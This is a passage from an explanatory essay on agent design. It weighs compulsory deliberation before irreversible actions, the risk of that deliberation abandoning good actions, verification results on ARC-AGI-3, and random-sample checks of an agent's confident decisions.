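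A simpler rule is to require deliberation before any action the agent can't undo, such as tipping a kettle or deleting a file, however confident the agent is. This adds little planning time if such actions are rare. An arm that needs 16 seconds to plan a movement would take almost four and a half hours to plan 1,000 movements, but less than three minutes to plan only the ten that are irreversible. However, someone has to list the irreversible actions in advance, and a robot may not recognise that an ordinary push will knock a glass off the table.

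Compulsory deliberation can also lead an agent to abandon a good action. When the stakes are high, this risk matters more than the time deliberation takes. If a mistake is 50 times as bad, the threshold in the example falls only from 13 to 9 percent, because deliberation still makes the agent abandon one good action in 20. Designers can reduce this risk by letting deliberation block an action but not replace it with another. Wrongly blocking an action then usually means a delay or a question to a person.

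The third answer is to check every first idea briefly, as fire commanders do when they imagine carrying out an order before giving it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 to compare a text-based agent with one that includes verification. On the first 16 public games in alphabetical order, the agent with verification scored 100 percent on every game at extra-high effort, while the text-based agent averaged 91 percent and left levels unsolved in two games. At maximum effort, both averaged about 98 percent. The runs were exploratory, but they suggest that a routine check helps most when the model would otherwise think less.

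Checks take time too. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which concerns agents that operate computer programs through the screen, weighs the benefit of checking a result against the resources it uses, as it does for reasoning and tool use. An agent that doesn't have time to check everything could check a random sample of the decisions it feels sure about. If 10 percent of 2,000 such decisions are wrong, checking 5 percent of them, or 100, should reveal about ten mistakes. Those mistakes would show that the agent's confidence is misplaced and provide examples for retraining the switch. The check has to use evidence the policy didn't use, such as a new camera image or the actual outcome, because an agent that only thinks again may repeat its mistake.
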